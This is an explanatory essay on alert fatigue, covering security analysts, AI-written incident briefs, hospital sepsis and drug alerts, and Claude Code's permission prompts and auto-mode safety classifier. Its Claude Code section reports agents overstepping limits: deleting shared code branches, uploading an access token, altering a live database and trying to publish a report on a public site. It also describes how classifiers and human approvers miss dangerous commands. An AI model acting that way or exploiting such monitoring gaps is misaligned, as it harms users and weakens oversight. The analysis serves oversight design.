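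Alahmadi and colleagues recommend that alarms be reliable, explainable, analytical (supporting the analyst's own reasoning), contextual and transferable (adaptable to each organisation). They also report that analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks passed on many doubtful alarms because they worried about fines or looking incompetent if they missed an attack. An agent penalised in training only for missed problems would probably also learn to escalate too much.

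Operators can miss information they need even when it is somewhere in the system. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at one European centre 30 minutes to judge six real cases and explain their answers. The analysts complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or in the database of the company's machines. They did best on a scheduled security scan, which all 12 recognised as harmless. Eight could explain why, using the database record that identified the machine as a scanner. An agent that knows such a fact should put it in the message instead of linking to the database.

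The analysts classified 60 of the 72 alarms correctly, or 83%, but gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those 60. In one case, involving developers' network traffic, 11 analysts were right but only one gave the correct reason. Moosmann and colleagues think the analysts often relied on intuition. They had about five minutes per case, so some may also have understood more than they wrote down.

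These results suggest that a correct decision by the operator isn't enough to show that an escalation was good. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67% without reading anything. A better test would also ask operators for their reasons and include enough cases where the obvious answer is wrong.

### AI-written incident briefs

AI agents now investigate incidents and write briefs for on-call engineers. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) tested an agent that posts its brief in the chat thread where the alert appeared. Its instructions require it to cite evidence for each claim, list any data it could not retrieve and write "Unknown" where it has no evidence. The software also rejects a brief that lacks the minimum evidence for that type of alert. For a program that keeps crashing, for instance, the agent must have checked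 both the program's state and its logs.

ARGUS correctly identified the cause of all ten faults that the researchers deliberately introduced. For nine of them, it had at least one matching set of diagnostic instructions, so the test shows less about how it handles unfamiliar problems. Six engineers at a partner company trusted its diagnoses but doubted its recommended fixes. Senja and colleagues conclude that an agent should focus on diagnosis first and propose commands only as a separate, explicitly authorised function.

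Engineers trust a brief more readily if they can check it. According to *Log-Insight* (2026), engineers were at first reluctant to act on AI-written summaries during serious outages. Each report now includes the figures behind its conclusions, for example that a server address appears in 15.3% of error logs and in none of the logs from successful requests. Engineers can verify such a figure in under 30 seconds, which they described as the main reason they could use the reports.

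It is less clear that these agents shorten incidents. D'Antonio and Xie followed one for 17 weeks, during which it commented on 232 incident tickets for a team of eight on-call engineers. Its median time to first comment was 36 seconds. In the first phase, the average time to resolve an alarm fell from 12.9 days in week three to less than a day in week eight. In the second phase, it rose from about one day in week six to almost nine in week seven. The study had no control group, and the ticketing system didn't record the time to diagnosis, which the researchers would have preferred to measure.

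*Diviner* (2026) reports a larger effect from several thousand incidents. Where experts had written instructions and workflows for their own systems, incidents handled with the agent took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation. Elsewhere the reduction was between 0 and 10%. The agent may not account for the whole difference, since the assisted incidents may have been easier or the teams that wrote instructions may have been better organised. Still, the gap suggests that local knowledge matters as much here as it does to security analysts.

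Another possible measure is the engineer's workload. *DrP* (2025) compares the steps an engineer takes with and without Meta's automated investigation platform in three scenarios. The platform cut the number of steps by a factor of 4 to 20, and the only one left was reading the results. It also allows junior engineers to handle complex investigations. But fewer steps mean less of the hands-on practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed for when the automation fails.

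Researchers have also tried to score the briefs themselves. For *Assess and Summarize* (2023), the people responsible for each outage ranked several summaries by usefulness and readability. They already knew what had happened, so their rankings are weak evidence of whether a newcomer would understand the summaries. In *SLS-Bench* (2026), an AI judge follows a scoring guide to compare a summary with a reference account of the incident, including what triggered it, how it developed and what remains uncertain. The judge scores format separately, so good formatting can't mask a wrong diagnosis. Neither method tests what an engineer does after reading the summary.

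### What an agent could copy

Suppose an agent is investigating failed payments at an online shop and has to wake the engineer on call. It might write:

> "At 02:20, about 8% of card payments are failing. This began at 01:40. Please decide whether to switch to the backup payment provider, which charges higher fees. I have ruled out the 01:15 software release, because I restored the previous version at 01:52 and the failure rate did not change. The previous version is still running. I have also ruled out database overload, because the load has been normal since midnight. I think the fault is at our main payment provider, because every failed payment timed out waiting for its reply, but I cannot see the provider's systems. I still have control and will change nothing while I wait. If nobody answers by 02:30, I will page the second engineer on call. If you reply 'I have control', I will stop,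 confirm that I have stopped, and stay available for questions."

The agent gives the evidence against each discarded cause, so the engineer can reopen one if the evidence looks weak. It includes times because a cause ruled out at 01:52 may have become possible again by 02:20. The agent also reports that the older software is still running. Otherwise, the engineer might assume that the failed fix had left the system unchanged.

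Ordinary code should write a running log as the agent works, to support the agent's message. The agent should keep a short, current summary at the top of the log and link each claim to the relevant entry, so that a tired engineer doesn't have to search for the current state.

It can be harder to see who controls software than who controls a desk. The engineer may take over while a command that the agent started is still running, much as Mary's colleague changed the servers without her knowledge. Before it confirms the takeover, the agent should stop its unfinished commands or list any that it can't safely stop. The system can then withdraw the agent's permission to make changes. The agent can still answer questions for as long as the engineer wants. Mission control could only arrange this kind of overlap by paying two people for the same hour.

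Companies could test these practices fairly easily. Google already has engineers role-play incidents that colleagues have solved. A company could have engineers join such an exercise halfway through, give some the list of discarded causes and others only the chat log, and compare how quickly they find the right cause and whether they can explain it. Some exercises should use a list that wrongly rules out the real cause. A correct list saves time, but an incorrect one could stop an engineer from looking in the right place.

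## Hospital alerts: what happens when most warnings are false

Hospital software interrupts clinicians all day with warnings that two drugs interact, a patient is due a vaccine, or someone may be developing a dangerous infection. Most of these warnings, like most of the alarms security analysts receive, need no action. Hospital records include both the warning and what the clinician did next, so researchers can measure how people respond to a system that is usually wrong.

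### How often doctors dismiss drug warnings

When a doctor prescribes a risky combination of drugs, the software shows a warning. The doctor can accept it, usually by changing the prescription, or *override* it and carry on. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a systematic review that found override rates of 49% to 96%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. For inpatients there, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs.

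A doctor may have good reason to override an alert, such as knowing that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at drug-interaction alerts in American primary care. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other 158 included drug combinations that could damage the heart or cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. In this sample, the software warned too much and doctors also ignored good advice, so a high override rate alone can't show which is happening.

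### Two explanations of alert fatigue

Ancker and colleagues distinguished two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is overload, where people have too much information and too little time or attention to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, where a particular alert loses its effect as people get used to it. A hospital should remove useless alerts or simplify the work if the cause is overload, and retire old alerts or change how they look if it is desensitisation.

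Ancker and colleagues tested both on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

Acceptance of reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had received the same reminder about the same patient within a year. Acceptance fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. The evidence suggests that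 too many uninformative alerts cause overload, but not that the amount of work does.

To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six new reminders over time. Only the flu vaccine reminder showed an early peak and then a decline, which was probably seasonal, since more patients would have had the vaccine elsewhere by then. But six reminders are a small sample, and clinicians who already received thousands a year may have given new ones little attention from the first day. An earlier study did find desensitisation, with doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

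The study compares different clinicians, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. For example, clinicians with sicker patients get more reminders and may have good reasons to postpone some. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode later repeats 88% of the time, but they may have had the same good reason each time.

Either way, the repeated alerts achieved little. An agent should record the operator's answer and raise the same question again only if something relevant has changed. It should begin with the change, for example "The supplier has now cancelled the order. You told me on Monday not to contact them."

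### Why rare problems produce mostly false alerts

Even a good detector raises mostly false alerts when the problem is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a condition. A detector with 80% recall finds 16 of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 980 healthy patients, it raises 98 false alerts. Its precision is 16 out of 114, or 14%.

The general formula is:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

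Here b is the *base rate* (the share of patients who have the condition), r is the recall, and f is the share of healthy patients the detector wrongly flags. Most detectors give each patient a score and raise an alert when it exceeds a threshold. Changing the threshold moves r and f together, while b depends on the patients. The table gives invented examples of changes in the threshold and in the base rate.

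| Change | Patients with the condition, per 1,000 | Recall | Healthy patients flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80% | 10% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Stricter threshold | 20 | 60% | 3% | 12 | 29 | 29% |
| Looser threshold | 20 | 95% | 25% | 19 | 245 | 7% |
| More common condition | 100 | 80% | 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Rarer condition | 5 | 80% | 10% | 4 | 100 | 4% |

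Real hospitals show the same effect. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save the patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested one detector at four American health systems, with the threshold set at each to catch 60% of patients with sepsis. The detector wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis in Cleveland, compared with 12% at a hospital in Oregon. Yet only 20% of the patients it flagged in Cleveland had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer in Cleveland, affecting 1.8% of patients rather than 6.4%.

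An agent that asks for approval before actions that seem risky has the same problem. If only one action in 500 is dangerous, most of its requests will be about harmless actions, and operators may start to approve them by reflex.

A second check can filter out false alerts. Suppose a nurse examines all 114 flagged patients in the first example and passes on 90% of the true cases and 20% of the false ones. The doctor then hears about 34 patients, 14 of whom have the condition, so precision rises from 14% to 42%. An agent can often run the second check itself, for instance by looking for a backup before it warns that a deletion may be permanent. The gain will be smaller if both checks rely on the same evidence.

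### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released its first sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

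When the model raised an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis, compared with about 7% for patients in general. Staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case, and doctors already knew about many of those cases. The alert could have made the most difference for patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, but they accounted for only 183 of the 6,971 stays with an alert, or about one in 38.

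The model's training helps explain this. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh says that Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Singh objected to Epic's definition of sepsis but did not think its analysis was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than chance when using only data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

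Training an agent on past operator interventions could repeat this mistake, because the agent may learn to flag problems that operators had already noticed. Its training data should include problems that everyone missed at the time, and tests should give it only the information available before anyone reacted.

By 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

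### TREWS and the problem of comparing fast and slow responses

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes two features meant to reduce false alerts. The system accounts for other illnesses that can look like sepsis and, because of feedback from clinicians, it alerts only after a sign of organ trouble appears. This delays the alert somewhat but gives the clinician a specific sign to check.

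TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over 469,419 hospital visits, and its recall was 82%. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, more than half of them within an hour, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. This 38% is not directly comparable with the Epic model's 12%, because clinicians who had just seen the alert judged the TREWS cases, whereas the Michigan researchers applied a fixed definition to the records.

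*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a study by Adams and colleagues (2022) in which TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The study analyzed outcomes for 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. These patients did better if a clinician confirmed the alert soon after it appeared.

Nobody assigned patients at random to a fast or slow response, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A clinician may confirm an alert quickly because the ward is quiet and well staffed, and patients on such a ward would probably do better even without an alert. If the sickest patients get the fastest response, the comparison could instead understate the benefit of responding quickly. Researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. Because the comparison is between fast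 and slow responses to an alert, it also can't show how the same patients would have done in a hospital without TREWS.

A company could misread its own data in the same way. If tasks go better when operators answer an agent quickly, that may be because easy questions get quick answers. To find out whether the escalations help, the company could show them to some operators and withhold them from others, at least for tasks where a mistake does little harm.

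### What newer systems and trials have found

Epic's second sepsis model is better than its first. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both on 227,091 hospital visits. At 60% recall, the new model's precision ranged from 13% to 26% across the four health systems, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. For the cases it caught, the new model typically warned between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. In the first hour, however, it gives no reliable score until a blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases began before then.

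The figures depend heavily on what counts as an alert. The model gives every patient a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can exceed the threshold dozens of times. If each score above the threshold counts as an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Counting each patient only once can therefore make a workload that would exhaust ward staff look tolerable. Measurements of an agent's precision should likewise include both the share of reported problems that were real and the number of messages the operator had to read.

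An alert can also appear correct because of the care it prompts. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if they received antibiotics and had samples taken to look for infection, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this effect was limited, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model came into use. The effect may be greater with a persuasive AI agent whose operator tends to agree with it.

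Accuracy still doesn't show whether patients benefit. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) ran a large randomised trial at five Saudi hospitals, reported in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. Alerts ran silently on every ward at first, and the wards then switched to visible alerts in random order. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and came with a guide to assessing and treating the patient.

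According to the Critical Care Reviews appraisal, 3.2% of patients with visible alerts died in hospital, compared with 3.1% of those without them. After the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and changes over time, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts. The adjustment matters because the trial took place during the pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group. A benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it depends on the statistical model being right.

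The alerts did change how staff treated patients. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when the alert was visible, compared with 6.8% when it was silent. But patients in the visible-alert group were also more likely to start dialysis and to develop *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can cause. These differences may not all be due to the alerts. Still, false alerts can lead to unnecessary treatment as well as wasted attention. Similarly, an agent's mistaken warning could lead an operator to shut down a working service.

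Other results are encouraging but uneven. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. *Digital innovation in healthcare* compared deaths in three English hospital groups before and after they introduced sepsis screening tools. After allowing for the fact that deaths were already falling, it found a significant reduction in two of the three groups.

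### Remedies that hospitals have tried

The simplest remedy is to remove alerts that nobody needs. In one before-and-after study that Ancker and colleagues cite, a hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts and its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The rate could fall this much without the pharmacists becoming more attentive or changing their behaviour at all. Suppose they accept 7 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override. They still accept the same 7, now out of 50, so the override rate falls to 86%. The change spares the pharmacists 50 interruptions, which is worthwhile in itself, but it doesn't make any more patients safer.

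Hospitals can also suppress repeat alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated a rule that blocked further sepsis alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. A fixed block could hide a patient's sudden decline, so a sensible rule would allow a new alert if the evidence became much stronger.

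Another approach is to sort alerts by urgency, so that only the most serious ones interrupt. Some hospitals also make serious warnings harder to dismiss. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a Japanese hospital whose system distinguishes drug combinations that doctors should never prescribe from those that are only relatively inadvisable. Requiring a password to override an alert may make a doctor pause, but it adds no information about the patient. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reviews tiered alerts, requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert, and software that learns which alerts a doctor ignores. Each has proved workable at single hospitals, which is limited evidence for recommending any of them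 widely. The software is also risky, because it will stop showing careless doctors warnings that they ignore but need.

Clinicians who are asked to give a reason for overriding an alert don't always give one. In the two Saudi hospitals with 4.4 million drug alerts, 38% of overrides had no recorded reason. It would probably be more useful for the alert to include the reason it was triggered, such as a test result, so that the clinician can quickly judge whether it applies. But the sepsis studies don't isolate the effect of an explanation, so this recommendation is based more on common sense than on measurement.

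The evidence is better for linking the alert to an action. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, the hospital added a warning flag to the patient's record and automatically notified a pharmacist, who could help prepare the antibiotics. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other patients. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The trial tested the flag and the notification together, so the pharmacist may account for most of the improvement. An agent could similarly send a question about a refund to someone who can issue one, and prepare the refund for approval.

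Timing also matters. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. One wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, so they wouldn't have to keep the tests in mind. An agent with several minor questions could likewise send them together at the end of a stage of work. Another participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them. A lack of complaints from operators is therefore weak evidence that an agent's escalations are useful.

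### Whether fewer alerts mean more missed patients

Raising the threshold removes some true alerts as well as false ones. In the table above, the stricter threshold cuts the total from 114 alerts to 41, but it also misses four more patients. Better precision would do little to make up for a death that followed a missed alert.

But an alert only helps if somebody acts on it. If staff who receive 114 alerts act on half of the true ones, they help 8 of the 20 patients. The stricter threshold produces 12 true alerts, so staff would have to act on more than two-thirds of them to help more patients. The results from New York suggest that people accept a larger share of alerts when they receive fewer. They don't show whether the increase is that large, or whether it includes the true alerts. A hospital should test whether its own staff respond this way before it gives up the extra true alerts.

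The number of available staff also limits the choice of threshold. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting the threshold according to the workload it creates. If a team has time to check only about 40 patients in every 1,000, it can't achieve the recall shown in the table for the looser settings, because it can't check everyone they flag. The right threshold also differs between health systems. To reach 60% recall with Epic's second model, one health system needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37, even though each had tuned the model on its own patients. A company that copies another's confidence threshold for its agents could get far more questions, or far fewer, than it expected.

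Some ways of reducing false alerts miss few or no additional true cases. A better detector can raise fewer false alerts at the same recall, as Epic's second model did, and a second check can remove many false alerts while losing a few true ones. Someone can also review a list of the cases below the threshold once a day. A daily review works when an agent is unsure how to spell a customer's name, but it comes too late for a bank transfer that the agent will make in five minutes.

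The share of all real problems that lead to the right action is a more useful measure than the override rate, for both hospitals and agents. It equals recall multiplied by the share of true alerts that people act on correctly. In the example, the looser threshold achieves 80% × 50%, or 40%. If staff acted correctly on 75% of the true alerts under the stricter threshold, it would achieve 60% × 75%, or 45%, with about a third as many interruptions.

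## Claude Code's permission prompts: asking for approval many times a day

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands on their computer, for example to test a program or delete a folder. By default, it originally asked for approval before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The developer could allow the action, refuse it, or tell Claude Code not to ask about similar ones again.

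These prompts address a real risk. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's records in which the agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token, and tried to alter a live database. In each case, the agent was trying to help but did more than the user wanted.

Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like the override rate for hospital alerts, this figure alone can't show whether people are paying attention. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too.

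By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad, such as allowing any Python program to run, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

Some of these users may still be supervising the agent in another way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent at about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works when an agent is slowly going in the wrong direction, but it's less useful for a deletion that takes half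 a second.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Before it starts work, Claude Code can also present a plan, which the user can edit, approve or reject as a whole. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* suggests that users most want to use their judgement on the overall strategy. Nobody has tested why the rates differ, so the explanations below are interpretation.

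A task usually has one plan but may need dozens of commands, so reading the plan requires less patience than approving each command. Plans are also easier to understand than commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes show much more. Even a short command can be hard to assess from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

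A plan also offers a real choice, because someone who rejects it can ask for a different approach, whereas refusing a command holds up work they have already requested. Developers seem to step in more often over the approach than over risky commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 65% of 203 developers said they step in because a coding agent has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, and 34% said they do so because it is about to run a risky command.

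However, the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention directly, because plans may be wrong more often than commands, and many rejections may be requests for a small change. A plan also can't cover a command the agent chooses only after its first attempt fails, so approving plans can replace only some of the prompts.

### The experiment with a planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

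The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. A *classifier*, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
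|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could veto a command, together they would stop 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their average rate they would have caught about 16, so these commands were probably harder for everyone to recognise.

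The figure of 943 assumes that a person can't overrule the classifier. Each block could instead become a question to the user, who would have the final say. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, so if users answered the same way, this arrangement would stop only 137. People would probably be more careful with a rare prompt that explains why the classifier blocked the command, but the experiment didn't test this.

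Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's performance stayed level. The decline looks like the alert fatigue that hospitals report, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned how many prompts each tester saw before a dangerous command. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Wu and colleagues still treat the effect of repeated prompts as a hypothesis for future studies.

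Even early in the session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, which is at least as important as the decline. If every dangerous command had come early, the overall refusal rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%. Asking less often may therefore help only a little unless something else about the prompt changes. It's also possible that the testers had learned to click "approve" in earlier work, and that the habit takes months of fewer prompts to fade.

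### Would developers protect their own code better?

The testers had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would harm nobody. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably look harder at a command to delete it.

Developers also know what they asked for, which the classifier is poor at judging. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user, for instance, had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), which doesn't clearly authorise it to overwrite the shared history. The user could have said immediately whether the request covered that. A paid tester doesn't have this knowledge, so the experiment may underestimate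 how much a real user adds.

Surveys give little reason to expect real users to be very careful, though. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who didn't. Some of these approvals may be reasonable, since a familiar command in a sandbox (an isolated environment) hardly needs close review.

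People may also overestimate their own care. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 47.7% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read the requests carefully. About a third said they had become less careful over time. The survey covered different people from Anthropic's testers, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on asking its operators whether they read the prompts.

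Another limitation of the experiment is that every planted command was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier evaluation also measured false blocks and found that the classifier stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. Even a rate that low matters, because dangerous actions are rare too. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and the classifier caught 83% of those, it would stop about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones in every 10,000, so only about one block in six would be justified.

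Anthropic was also studying its own product, which it promotes partly as a way to let the agent work longer without interruption. Its article doesn't list the planted commands, so readers can't judge how obvious they were. An independent group could repeat the study with commands chosen by other experts.

### What the real sessions can and cannot show

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how harmful each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

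Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. People who handle live databases may prefer to approve each command themselves, and they have more opportunities to cause serious harm. Anthropic's result would then partly reflect the work each group does.

Starting from flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes look different. As an invented example, suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 10 of which contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 10. If they also flag 150 harmless sessions with manual approval and 410 with the classifier, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3% (10 of 160) with manual approval and 2.4% (10 of 420) with the classifier. A fairer comparison would assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions.

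### Plain-language prompts for people who don't write software

One independent experiment used much clearer prompts, which described each action in ordinary words, with the amount, recipient or data involved. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans who work outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day, which took about 11 minutes on average. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

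People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. The plain wording may partly explain why this is so much higher than 13.6%, but the studies also differ in other ways. Yan's participants saw 7 unrequested actions among 18, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command that might come after dozens of ordinary ones. Yan's unrequested actions were also milder, and some were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed.

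For a second group, an AI model approved the 8 actions it considered safe and left 10 for the participant, including all 7 unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, so cutting the prompts by almost half didn't make people noticeably better at spotting the problems. But 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so we can learn little from the study about how cutting prompts would affect someone who normally sees a hundred.

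A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and later approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The group that had to review every action individually approved 40%. The comparison is imperfect, partly because people who chose "never" did not see those prompts and partly because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules. Still, a person explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, so choosing "ask" offered little protection when people usually said yes.

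### Anthropic's answer: automate the routine checks

In August 2026 Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, low-risk actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project go ahead, and the classifier checks the rest. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

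Many of the classifier's blocks are probably false alarms, so sending each one to the user would bring back many of the interruptions. Claude Code instead gives the agent the reason for the block, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. In one case inside Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

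After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. This is a sensible moment to involve a person, but the user must then judge the most troubled sessions through the kind of prompt that testers usually approved without noticing the danger. The user may also have seen very little of the session until then. The operators Bainbridge described had the same difficulty when they suddenly had to step in at a plant that had run automatically for weeks.

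Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also concedes in its earlier article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action. Even so, the evidence supports auto mode for the many users who approve almost everything or have turned the prompts off, though auto mode doesn't help those who still check carefully to keep doing so.

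### The case for supporting the operator

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. An agent produces more material than a person can follow, so the person starts to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Like Bainbridge, they also warn that people lose skills they no longer use.

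Mitchell and colleagues then add a step that isn't in Bainbridge's account of industrial plants. Companies may use people's approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. Tired operators approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on their approvals produces more of these summaries and makes close scrutiny less likely, even if nobody intends it. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and don't measure it. In Anthropic's experiment, though, testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and a model trained on those answers would learn that most dangerous commands are acceptable. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

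The paper proposes many remedies. Some change how operators make each decision, such as asking them to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or grouping related actions into one review. Others are the employer's responsibility, including breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors and give people who miss them a rest or more training. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a test of this kind. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results against staff.

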